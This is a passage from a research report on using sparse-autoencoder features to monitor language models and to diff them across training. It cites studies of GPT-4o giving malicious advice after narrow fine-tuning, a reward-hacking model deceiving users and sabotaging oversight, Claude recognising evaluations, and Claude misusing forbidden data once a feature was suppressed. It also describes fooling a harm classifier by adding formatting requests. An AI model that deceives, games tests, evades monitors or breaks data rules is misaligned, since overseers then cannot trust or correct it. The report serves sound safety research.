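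Choosing a domain means guessing where misbehaviour will occur. Using the bank's own chats requires little guessing, but adding text about hacking or biological weapons requires someone to have anticipated the problem. A narrow domain may also provide too little data for stable features.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much data an SAE needs. They trained four types of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was fairly close with 5 million tokens and very close with 25 million. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, had a close match in the SAE trained on 500 million.

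A few million tokens of chats may be enough for an alarm based on reconstruction error, but are less likely to yield a stable set of features to count.

Results also depended on how the activations were selected. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with repeatedly picking the activation farthest from those already chosen. The second method gave more interpretable features in 79% of comparisons, but random selection preserved reconstruction better. An operator who trains on unusual activations to find rare features may therefore get a less reliable error alarm on ordinary text.

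### Same data, different features

Even with plenty of data, whether a concept gets a feature depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They matched the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

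The two SAEs for Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of their features. The two for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. The unshared features were less interpretable on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

Differences between SAEs trained on the same data are particularly bad for the novelty count. The features that fired most often tended to appear in every SAE, while the rarest tended to appear in only one, although some fairly common features were unshared too. Never-seen features are mostly rare, so the novelty count relies on the features least likely to reappear after retraining. A bank could miss an anomaly with one SAE and detect it with another trained on the same chats.

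Using several SAEs increases the chance that at least one has the necessary feature, but only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight. The nine SAEs contained roughly 100,000 such features in total, and any of them could cause harmless alarms. The operator could require two SAEs to raise an alarm on the same text, but that would discard a real alarm if only one of them had the right feature.

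A larger dictionary can have features for rarer concepts, but Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features between training runs. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty shared a larger proportion than TopK SAEs, and longer training increased the overlap.

More data alone can't guarantee that two SAEs will learn the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will approach the same features as one trained on all of it, but only under several conditions. Two of these are that there is a single best set of features, apart from their order, and that training finds it. If several sets are equally good, two SAEs can learn different ones however much data they are trained on.

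The differences may be less serious than they look from the percentages. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues later found that features which vary between runs contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small regions of activation space that reappear from run to run. Different SAEs may therefore divide the same region differently. One might have a single feature for blue squares while another has separate features for the colour and the shape, so the same blue square could raise the novelty count in only one of them.

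An operator could instead measure how much of each activation lies in one of these regions, regardless of which features divide that region. This should make the score less dependent on the training run. But the score would not distinguish a blue square from a blue circle if both lie in the same region, so using it alongside the novelty count would be safer than replacing the count.

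## Can the method show what further training has changed?

Developers who train a model further can usually run the old version too and compare the features of both on the same text. This comparison, called model diffing, has found real changes in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in one case before the main behavioural test showed anything wrong. In most cases, though, the researchers already knew what kind of change they were looking for.

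### From two models to a short list of features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure used on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It starts with a model, a fine-tuned copy that misbehaves, and a set of prompts that bring out the misbehaviour.

1. Run the prompts through both versions and encode the activations with the same SAE.
2. Rank the features by how much their average value rose.
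3. Add each top feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtract it, and check whether the behaviour changes.
4. Read the texts that most strongly activate the features that passed this test.

The ranking uses the difference

$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ is the average value of feature $i$ over all tokens of all prompts, excluding the standing instructions that precede the user's message. Adding or subtracting a direction is called steering. It replaces each activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If a positive $\alpha$ makes the original model misbehave and a negative one makes the fine-tuned copy behave better, the direction probably helps to cause the behaviour. A large $\Delta_i$ can't show this by itself,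 because a feature can also rise as a side effect. But steering requires generating and grading many answers for each feature, so researchers use the ranking to decide which features to test.

Because averages can hide rare events, a developer may also want a novelty count that uses the old version's activity on the same prompts as reference data.

If the comparison includes answers that each version of the model wrote itself, some of the difference in features comes from the different words. Developers can avoid this by comparing activations on the prompts alone, or by having both versions read the same answers.

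### Three kinds of change

Further training can affect a model's features in at least three ways, and a frozen dictionary (the same SAE applied to both versions of the model) shows some of them better than others. The examples in the table are based on a hypothetical update to a bank's assistant.

| Change | Example | What a frozen dictionary shows |
|---|---|---|
| An existing feature fires more | A feature for sales pressure starts to fire on ordinary questions about savings | The feature's average rises |
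| The model learns a new direction | The model starts to represent a category of customer that it never distinguished before | Higher reconstruction error, or familiar features firing oddly |
| Existing features connect differently | A feature for elderly customers used to lead to a fuller explanation and now leads to a sales pitch | It depends on where the connection changed |

Suppose the SAE reads layer 16 of a 32-layer model. If training changes the connection in layer 10, the feature for sales pitches may now fire at layer 16 whenever an elderly customer asks something. The developer would see only an existing feature firing more. If training changes only layer 20, every $\Delta_i$ is zero on the same text, because the SAE can't detect changes in later layers. If a second SAE at layer 24 showed a change, the developer would know that it occurred between the two layers, but not which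 connection was responsible.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

The OpenAI study, by Wang and colleagues, concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow task badly starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 examples for each. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

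The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, before chat training. They ranked the features by their average rise in activation across nine misaligned models on 44 test prompts, and steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000. They then took the 40 that produced the most misalignment, tested them at a range of steering strengths, allowing no more than 10% of answers to be incoherent, and kept the best ten.

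Features are numbered by their place in the original ranking. The ten are numbers 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, so none of the nine features that rose most is among them. The ranking was useful for discarding more than 99.9% of the dictionary, but a developer who looked only at the top few features would have missed the ones that mattered.

Feature 10 had the strongest effect. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text, and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules in chats. Its highest activation on a prompt distinguishes such jailbreaks from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.96. Steering GPT-4o with it produces answers in the style of a comically evil villain, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad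 advice.

These features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, and the researchers found a reason why training would strengthen feature 10. Steering the original model with this feature lowered the training loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. A model that becomes more villainous therefore gets better at predicting bad advice, and the villainy carries over to other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation with a persona representation extracted before any harmful fine-tuning, using random directions as a control.

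A novelty count would miss this change if a single jailbreak in the reference data had activated feature 10, so the average is a better measure here. Among the models the researchers examined, the rise in feature 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned. However, they had selected the feature using many of the same misaligned models, so this result doesn't show how well it would separate misaligned from aligned models after a new kind of training.

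### Finding the change without knowing the behaviour

Feature 10 sometimes rose before the main test detected any misalignment. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, the feature rose substantially with only 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main test too, but in other tests it was more likely than a comparison model to deceive users and sabotage oversight.

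In a third experiment, feature 10 was less informative. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, and some of the models gave misaligned answers even though the feature was barely active. These models were also often incoherent, and misalignment was below 1% once the researchers excluded models above an incoherence limit. They think this misalignment is a different phenomenon, but a monitor that tracked only feature 10 would have missed those answers.

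Feature 10's rise at 5% shows that a known warning sign can appear early, but a developer facing an unfamiliar problem wouldn't know to watch that feature. To make the search more realistic, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking without the test prompts, using 100 random examples from each harmful training set. Feature 10 ranked 58th, and three sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Four others ranked between 316th and 795th, and two fell outside the top 1,000.

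A reviewer who read 100 descriptions would therefore have seen four of the ten features. "Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships" might have worried the reviewer, but "sarcasm in fiction" probably wouldn't have. The ranking also averaged nine harmful models, whereas a developer usually has one new version. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well an unsupervised approach would work for the next step, determining whether a feature causes misbehaviour.

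Harmless training also changes features, so the developer needs something to compare the changes with. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on harmful data with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same subject. If one model learns bad medical advice and the other learns good medical advice, features for hospitals and drugs should rise in both, and the comparison cancels out those increases. In each subject, the method keeps the 200 features with the largest positive difference and the 200 with the largest negative one. People then choose among them by reading their descriptions, giving priority to features that appear in several subjects.

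This control works well in an experiment, but someone has to know which training data are harmful. A developer without that knowledge could fine-tune several copies on data they trust and measure how much each feature normally changes. They would still need a high threshold, because even if every change were harmless and the changes followed a bell curve, the largest of 2.1 million would be about five standard deviations above the average.

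There is some evidence that SAEs can help people find a problem nobody has told them about. According to Wang and colleagues, Marks and colleagues reported a challenge in 2025 in which some teams used SAEs to identify an unknown problematic behaviour in a model and trace it to the training data. But these teams knew they were auditing a suspect model, so the challenge didn't test whether people who weren't looking for a problem would have noticed one from the features. The teams' success also doesn't show that they needed SAEs, since anyone with the training data can search the text directly.

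Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew about the misbehaviour and could easily reproduce it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. After months of training on many subjects, thousands of features might change for ordinary reasons, and the SAE might no longer fit the model.

### Ranking features by their effect

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) changed how OpenAI chose which features to steer. The old procedure compares two closely related models, one with the behaviour and one without, and lists the features that change most between them. Those features needn't cause the behaviour, so the list can leave out the most important causes. The new procedure needs only one model and ranks features by how much they contribute to a bad answer.

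To measure a feature's contribution directly, researchers could set the activation's component in the feature's direction to its usual value and see how much less likely the bad answer becomes. That would take a separate run of the model for each of about 2 million features. Attribution estimates all the effects from a single gradient, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in the activation. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, an average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ and a gradient $\mathbf{g}$ of the loss on the answer, the estimate for feature $i$ is

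$$\delta_i = -(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Suppose the activation's component in the feature's direction is 3, its average is 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2. Then $\delta_i = 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, so returning the component to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4. This estimate can be poor if the gradient changes much between 1 and 3.

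The researchers then subtract the feature's attribution for a good answer to the same prompt. If each extra unit of activation raises the loss on the good answer by 0.1, the feature's attribution for that answer is −0.2 and the difference is 0.6. Another feature might be 20 units above average, which would put it far ahead in a ranking by activation alone, but score zero because it affects the loss on both answers equally.

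The calculation covers the prompt tokens, where only the gradients differ between the two answers. The activations are identical because neither answer has begun. A monitor based only on which features fire on the prompt would therefore give the same result whether the model went on to answer well or badly.

The researchers tested the method on two models. One was trained to give inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. They used 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers for the first model and 148 pairs for the second. For each model, they compared the 100 features with the largest attribution differences to the 100 whose activations differed most between that model and an aligned one. The attribution group contained more features that could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour, and its features had a larger effect on average.

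The same feature came first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, and made the model's language aggressive and incendiary. But GPT-5 described the texts that activated the feature most strongly as long-form political argument. A reviewer with only that description might well have dismissed an alarm from this feature.

Attribution is better for explaining a known behaviour than for detecting an unknown one, because someone must first sort the answers into good and bad. It also uses each feature's direction whether or not the feature fires, so a direction can get a high score even when its feature is inactive in the SAE.

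### Claude learns to recognise tests

Anthropic compared features while assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for release. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version saved partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It checked that reconstruction error and the number of firing features stayed stable on other saved versions before comparing an early version with the final one.

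Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most on tests that tempt the model to misbehave. The table gives their ranks, and a dash means the feature was outside the top ten.

| Feature | Artificial temptations | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
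| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

These four features fill ten of the 40 places. Many of the other places hold features for things like colons in computer data, fragments of words and Japanese characters. On random chat questions, the features that rose the most mostly represented the format of a conversation. A reviewer therefore had to pick out the interesting features from many that looked trivial, and people at Anthropic rewrote the automatic labels of the ones they considered notable.

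The likely explanation is that Claude had become better at recognising that it was being tested. Claude's answers had already suggested this, because later versions more often said that a scenario looked like a test. For the artificial temptations, though, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the measurements can't merely reflect what Claude said in its answers.

Anthropic then steered the final model away from these features and others related to fiction and testing. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, especially cooperation with misuse. In one scenario, Claude normally refused to train a system on user data marked "do not use". When Anthropic suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, Claude used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Even in the worst case, the model behaved no worse overall than the older Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude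 Sonnet 4.

The comparison identified a general trend that affected behaviour, but the features were much less useful for predicting individual answers. Anthropic collected ten answers from the early version to each of 100 artificial temptations. Among answers that didn't mention being tested, the features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance.

A method without an SAE found the same trend. It exaggerates the difference between the two models' scores for each possible next token, which are called logits:

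$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, the amplified model is the same as the new model, and when $\alpha$ is 1, it goes beyond the new model by the full difference between the old and new models. The amplified model said it was being tested more often than the new model did, and often said so earlier. This method shows the change through answers that people can read, while the SAE identified specific directions that Anthropic could suppress.

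Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests, and recommended making such examinations of a model's internals standard before release. The comparison found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but Anthropic cautioned that this doesn't rule out deception.

### Later system cards

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, Anthropic again inspected the ten features that rose most on each test. On a test of whether Claude would help a user deceive others, two features for prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions) rose second and third most. Claude may have learned to refuse such requests by treating them as prompt injections. A feature for storytelling also rose on the blackmail, sabotage and crime tests, which might mean Claude increasingly saw the scenarios as fiction. Anthropic says the significance of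 these trends is unclear, and the card reports no steering experiment to settle it.

Anthropic also monitored selected features, including ones for deception and evaluation awareness, on a sample of the model's reinforcement learning transcripts. Neither kind increased substantially. One feature that promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful" rose early in post-training, but its meaning isn't obvious because it fired on a wide variety of tokens, including apparently random parts of images.

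The practice continued in 2026. *Section 4b*, from an independent summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled post-training transcripts and used features for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and reports that Anthropic used gradient attributions to identify which features mattered causally.

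This kind of monitoring is probably easier to act on than a list of formatting features, but somebody has to choose the concepts beforehand.

Further training hasn't removed the change that the 2025 comparison found. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, and that mentions of being tested are significantly more frequent than in earlier models. The effects on behaviour have been modest so far, but Anthropic considers the trend worth watching closely.

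### One dictionary for two models

A frozen SAE is poorly suited to finding directions that didn't exist when it was trained. Lindsey and colleagues introduced an alternative called a crosscoder in 2024, which learns features from both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain how it works. For a given input, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature values $z_j$ from both models' activations. It then reconstructs each model's activation using that model's own directions:

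$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{old}} = \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{old}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{old}} \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{new}} = \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{new}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{new}}$$

If a feature helps reconstruct only the new model's activations, its direction for the old model should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions with a score that is 0 for a feature found only in the old model, about 0.5 for a shared one and 1 for one found only in the new model.

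Unfortunately, the training method can make a shared feature look new. The original crosscoder adds a sparsity penalty of $\lambda z_j(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{old}}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{new}}\rVert)$ for each feature. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the new model and 0.3 in the old one, that the feature's value is 1, and that $\lambda$ is 0.6. The best length $b$ for the old direction minimises

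$$(0.3-b)^2 + 0.6\,b$$

over lengths of zero or more, and the answer is zero. The new direction has a best length of 0.7, so the concept gets a score of 1 and appears to be entirely new. Minder and colleagues call this "complete shrinkage".

The other problem, "latent decoupling", can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. With directions of length 1, a single shared feature adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty, and two separate features, one for each model, add the same total, $\lambda$ each. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and if the crosscoder learns separate features instead, one of them will look like something the new model has learned.

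A TopK-style crosscoder largely avoids both problems. It doesn't penalise the length of a direction, and it limits how many features can fire, so two separate features use up twice as much of that limit as one shared feature.

To test the apparently new features, Minder and colleagues calculated the scale $\beta$ at which each feature's direction for the new model best fits each model's activations, then divided the old model's $\beta$ by the new model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the new model, and one near one means it is equally present in both. Applying the same test separately to the old model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error shows which of the two problems has occurred. A shrunken feature appears in the error, while a decoupled one appears in the reconstruction, because other features represent it there.

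Researchers trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original kind produced 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only, but most failed the test. Most of the TopK version's chat-only features passed. These included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several reasons for refusing a request.

Minder and colleagues also checked whether the features accounted for the change in behaviour. They added the chat version's features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding all the TopK crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, but only 59% over whole answers. For whole answers, the reconstruction error contained at least as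 much information about the change as the features did, so a developer who inspected only the features would miss much of the change.

Among the 3,176 TopK features with the highest scores, the top half closed 50% of the gap over those first tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. The score therefore identified features that mattered to the chat model's behaviour in the TopK crosscoder, but not in the original crosscoder.

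Even a feature that passes these tests may not be a new direction. The base model might already have a feature for refusal that fires when a character in a novel refuses something, and chat training might make it fire on dangerous requests instead. The crosscoder computes one value per feature for both models, so it may need a separate feature for the new pattern. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started firing in different contexts. This seriously limits what the method can show about the effects of training.

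### Refitting the dictionary after training

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues proposed another approach, stage-wise model diffing. According to Wang and colleagues, the researchers start with an SAE for the original model and continue training it on the fine-tuned model's activations, the original model's activations for the fine-tuning data, or both. They then compare the old and new SAEs to see which features changed most. In the OpenAI studies, the researchers instead kept the SAE fixed and compared feature values.

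Refitting the SAE in two steps could help separate the effects of new text from those of new processing. Suppose a bank fine-tunes its assistant on conversations about mortgages. It could first refit the SAE on the original model's activations from those conversations. This might make a feature for loans more specific, even though the model hasn't changed. The bank could then continue the refit on the fine-tuned model's activations. If a feature changes direction during this second step, new text can't be the reason, because the conversations are the same.

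Because each refit starts from the existing SAE, the developer can follow a feature from one stage to the next, which is difficult with SAEs trained from scratch. But features may also change simply because the SAE is trained for longer. A useful control would be to train a second copy of the SAE by the same extra amount on the original model only, and to ignore changes that appear in both copies.

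## Is a feature dictionary better than raw activations or trained probes?

An operator can monitor activations without an SAE, either by measuring how far they are from normal ones or by training a probe to detect something specific. Published comparisons give little reason to prefer an SAE for raising the alarm. Probes are usually better at detecting a known problem, and on the Alice and Bob questions the novelty count scored almost the same as a simple distance on raw activations. An SAE can add a description of what was unusual, but it is less clear how much this helps a reviewer.

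| Method | What the operator needs first | What it returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on raw activations | Activations from normal use | One number | Gives no reason for the alarm |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples with and without the target | A score for that target | Can miss anything unlike the examples |
| SAE features | A trained SAE and activations from normal use | The features that fired unusually | May have no feature for what changed |

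### Early work on features as classifiers

In 2024, SAE features looked competitive even for detecting known problems. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary experiments at Anthropic on recognising harmful prompts about biological weapons. They used synthetic prompts to train one linear classifier on SAE features and another on raw activations, then tested both on several other datasets.

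When the classifiers used the highest value of each feature anywhere in the prompt, features did about as well as raw activations on synthetic data, or slightly better. On the one test set that wasn't synthetic, raw activations from Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better. Features helped most on prompts in other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or in encodings such as base64, where the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. However, the researchers had trained that SAE on a mix with 90% biology data, so they had already guessed that the problem would involve biology.

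The most useful result revealed a flaw in the classifier's synthetic training data. One feature that strongly lowered the classifier's estimate of harm fired on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italics. These requests appeared mostly in harmless prompts in the training data, so the classifier had learned to treat them as a sign that a prompt was harmless.

To test whether an attacker could exploit this, the team added each of three formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 new prompts as harmless, so the SAE had revealed a weakness even in the classifier that used only raw activations. The team also looked for weaknesses by examining the raw activations that mattered most. This suggested adding phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled the classifiers far less often.

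The experiments also gave a reason not to rely on features alone. A classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction errors did about as well as one trained on features or raw activations. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the sparsity penalty makes feature values too small, which leaves traces of every feature in the error, but they didn't investigate this. They also warn that features add considerable complexity and raw activations may be better when accuracy matters most.

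### DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a more demanding test. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, counting a prompt as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two innocuous rewrites that the training data didn't include.

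A linear probe on layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training data and held-out prompts of the same kind, and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature was much worse and did not fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

The team had expected the opposite. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, so it has many opportunities to learn accidental patterns. The researchers thought that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be more likely to learn what harmful prompts have in common.

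They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to see how much useful information the SAE discards. On familiar held-out prompts, these probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts only to 0.039. The SAE therefore discarded more useful information on unfamiliar text, where a monitor needs it most.

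A gap of 0.048 could make a large difference in detection, if it is a difference in AUROC, like the other scores, and if each probe's outputs for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. When flagging 1% of harmless prompts, a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 would then detect about 98% of harmful ones, while a probe at 0.951 would detect about half.

Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, or the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as meaningful ones.

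One commenter under the post argued that the test was unfair to SAEs because the dataset's definition of harmful intent might differ slightly from the concept the model uses, which is the one a good SAE should find. They suggested testing whether features can predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. That would be more relevant to monitoring, since an alarm about behaviour has to reflect what happens inside the model, even if that doesn't match a human category.

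Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a classifier that uses few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that a large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

The SAE did help in one way, by revealing an unintended difference between the two original datasets. Only the harmless one contained questions, so a feature for question marks was among the best at separating them. The team removed this difference before running the final tests, which probably helped the linear probe too. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to treat questions as harmless and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

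DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after these results and similar ones elsewhere, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling failures.

The linear probe got its excellent score on harmful requests, which are easy to collect and label. Other probes may not do as well, and the lie probes described earlier did worse on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. A probe is a strong choice when the operator has examples that resemble the real problem.

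### Later comparisons

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison than either earlier set of experiments, using 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. It examined conditions in which features might help, including scarce examples and incorrect labels. SAE features sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of other methods brought no consistent improvement.

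The comparison also weakens the case for the two main advantages that Anthropic had reported for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could match SAEs both at using information from many tokens and at finding accidental patterns in a dataset. According to Smith and colleagues, researchers could find the accidental patterns by running an ordinary linear probe over general text and reading the highest-scoring passages. If many of these passages contained questions, for example, the researcher would know that the probe had learned to detect questions.

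*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the team's results as "substantially more negative" than those in its own post a few months earlier.

Chen and colleagues' more recent cluster-based detector did better than raw activations on one model and worse on another, so an operator has to test SAE features against simpler methods on each model they monitor.

### Known and unknown concepts

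Unlike a detector for harmful intent, a monitor for never-seen features has no known target. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that this difference explains why only some studies find SAEs useful. When a concept is the input to a task, as in "Does this text mention dogs?", SAEs have many good alternatives. A classifier can learn from the full activation, which contains more information than the SAE's reconstruction of it. When the concept is the output, as in "What makes people click on headlines?", the researcher first needs a list of candidates, which an SAE provides.

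To study why some headlines attract more readers, a team trained an SAE on numerical representations of whole headlines. The team selected the features that predicted readership and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

Another example comes from a language model writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active when the model finished the first line. The researchers hadn't been looking for this feature, but it suggested that the model planned its rhyme in advance. They then confirmed this by intervening on the model.

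The argument convincingly describes what SAEs are good for, but its evidence is fairly thin. Its main study has the same five authors as the position paper. Peng and colleagues also say that the large negative evaluations are limited to known concepts, but Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison covered detecting accidental patterns, which is a form of discovery. However, the simple alternative in that comparison required labelled data to train a probe. An operator without labels couldn't use it, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter for unsupervised monitoring.

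Peng and colleagues gave the paper a milder title, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, but kept the same argument.

### Does an alarm count as discovery?

Monitoring for never-seen features resembles discovery because the operator learns the concept from the alarm instead of choosing it in advance. For example, the bank's assistant could trigger a feature labelled "impersonating an official" even if nobody had thought to look for impersonation.

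In another respect, monitoring is much more like detection than discovery. Peng and colleagues point out that discovery can tolerate unreliable features because researchers can check each hypothesis afterwards. If a feature suggests that questions make headlines more popular, they can count the questions in the headlines. Unreliable features harm detection more directly. A reviewer can correct a false alarm, but if the impersonation feature fails to fire on the only answer in which the assistant impersonates an official, the monitor raises no alarm and nobody checks the answer.

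None of the paper's examples is a real-time alarm. For AI safety and fairness, Peng and colleagues suggest asking which undesirable behaviours language models show, how they stereotype groups of people, and which features of an application affect an automated hiring decision. Researchers can answer all these questions from stored inputs and outputs. The rhyming example concerns a single output, but the researchers studied it afterwards and ran further experiments.

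The argument is therefore stronger for comparing large batches of answers, or a model before and after training, than for stopping a single answer. A feature can miss many cases in a batch and still fire often enough to reveal a change.

### How much is discovery worth?

In the comments under the DeepMind post, several researchers disagreed about how important it is to find problems that nobody anticipated. Tom McGrath called unsupervised learning "the only way to actually learn something new". Nanda wrote that most of the good applications of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses, but he was unsure whether this should be the field's central focus.

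Marks's personal estimate was that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding unanticipated problems, though Marks thought some of the others put the share near 100%. Marks expected most of the value to come from cases where people know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it.

Suppose a model learns to give answers that people approve of. It may be saying what it believes is correct, or what it thinks the person believes is correct. When the person knows the right answer, both lead to the same reply. When the person doesn't, nobody can label the reply reliably. So a probe is hard to train to tell the two apart, but somebody who understood the features involved might be able to.

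Marks had already tried something similar on a classifier that had learned to rely on gender in short biographies. People read descriptions of the classifier's features and removed the ones related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the experiment less impressive, but maintains that the method could help where no simple alternative exists.

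Rohin Shah, also a co-author of the DeepMind post, asked whether the problem would arise in practice. Interpretability takes a lot of effort, and Shah expected that similar effort put into data would usually produce examples that isolate the concern.

If Shah is right, an operator with a known concern should collect examples and train a probe. If Marks is right, the operator may do better to pick out relevant features, such as those for deceiving a user, and monitor them even when they aren't new. But in the DeepMind results, no single feature captured harmful intent well. On either view, the novelty count isn't the best choice for a known concern. Its value depends on problems nobody thought of, which are a substantial share of the total even by Marks's estimate.

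### Do explanations help reviewers?

An alarm based on raw distance shows only that an answer was unusual. With an SAE, a reviewer can also see which feature made it unusual, such as one for forged documents. In the earlier example, a reviewer spent 83 hours on about 1,000 harmless alarms. If feature labels let the reviewer dismiss 900 of them in 30 seconds each, the total would fall to about 16 hours.

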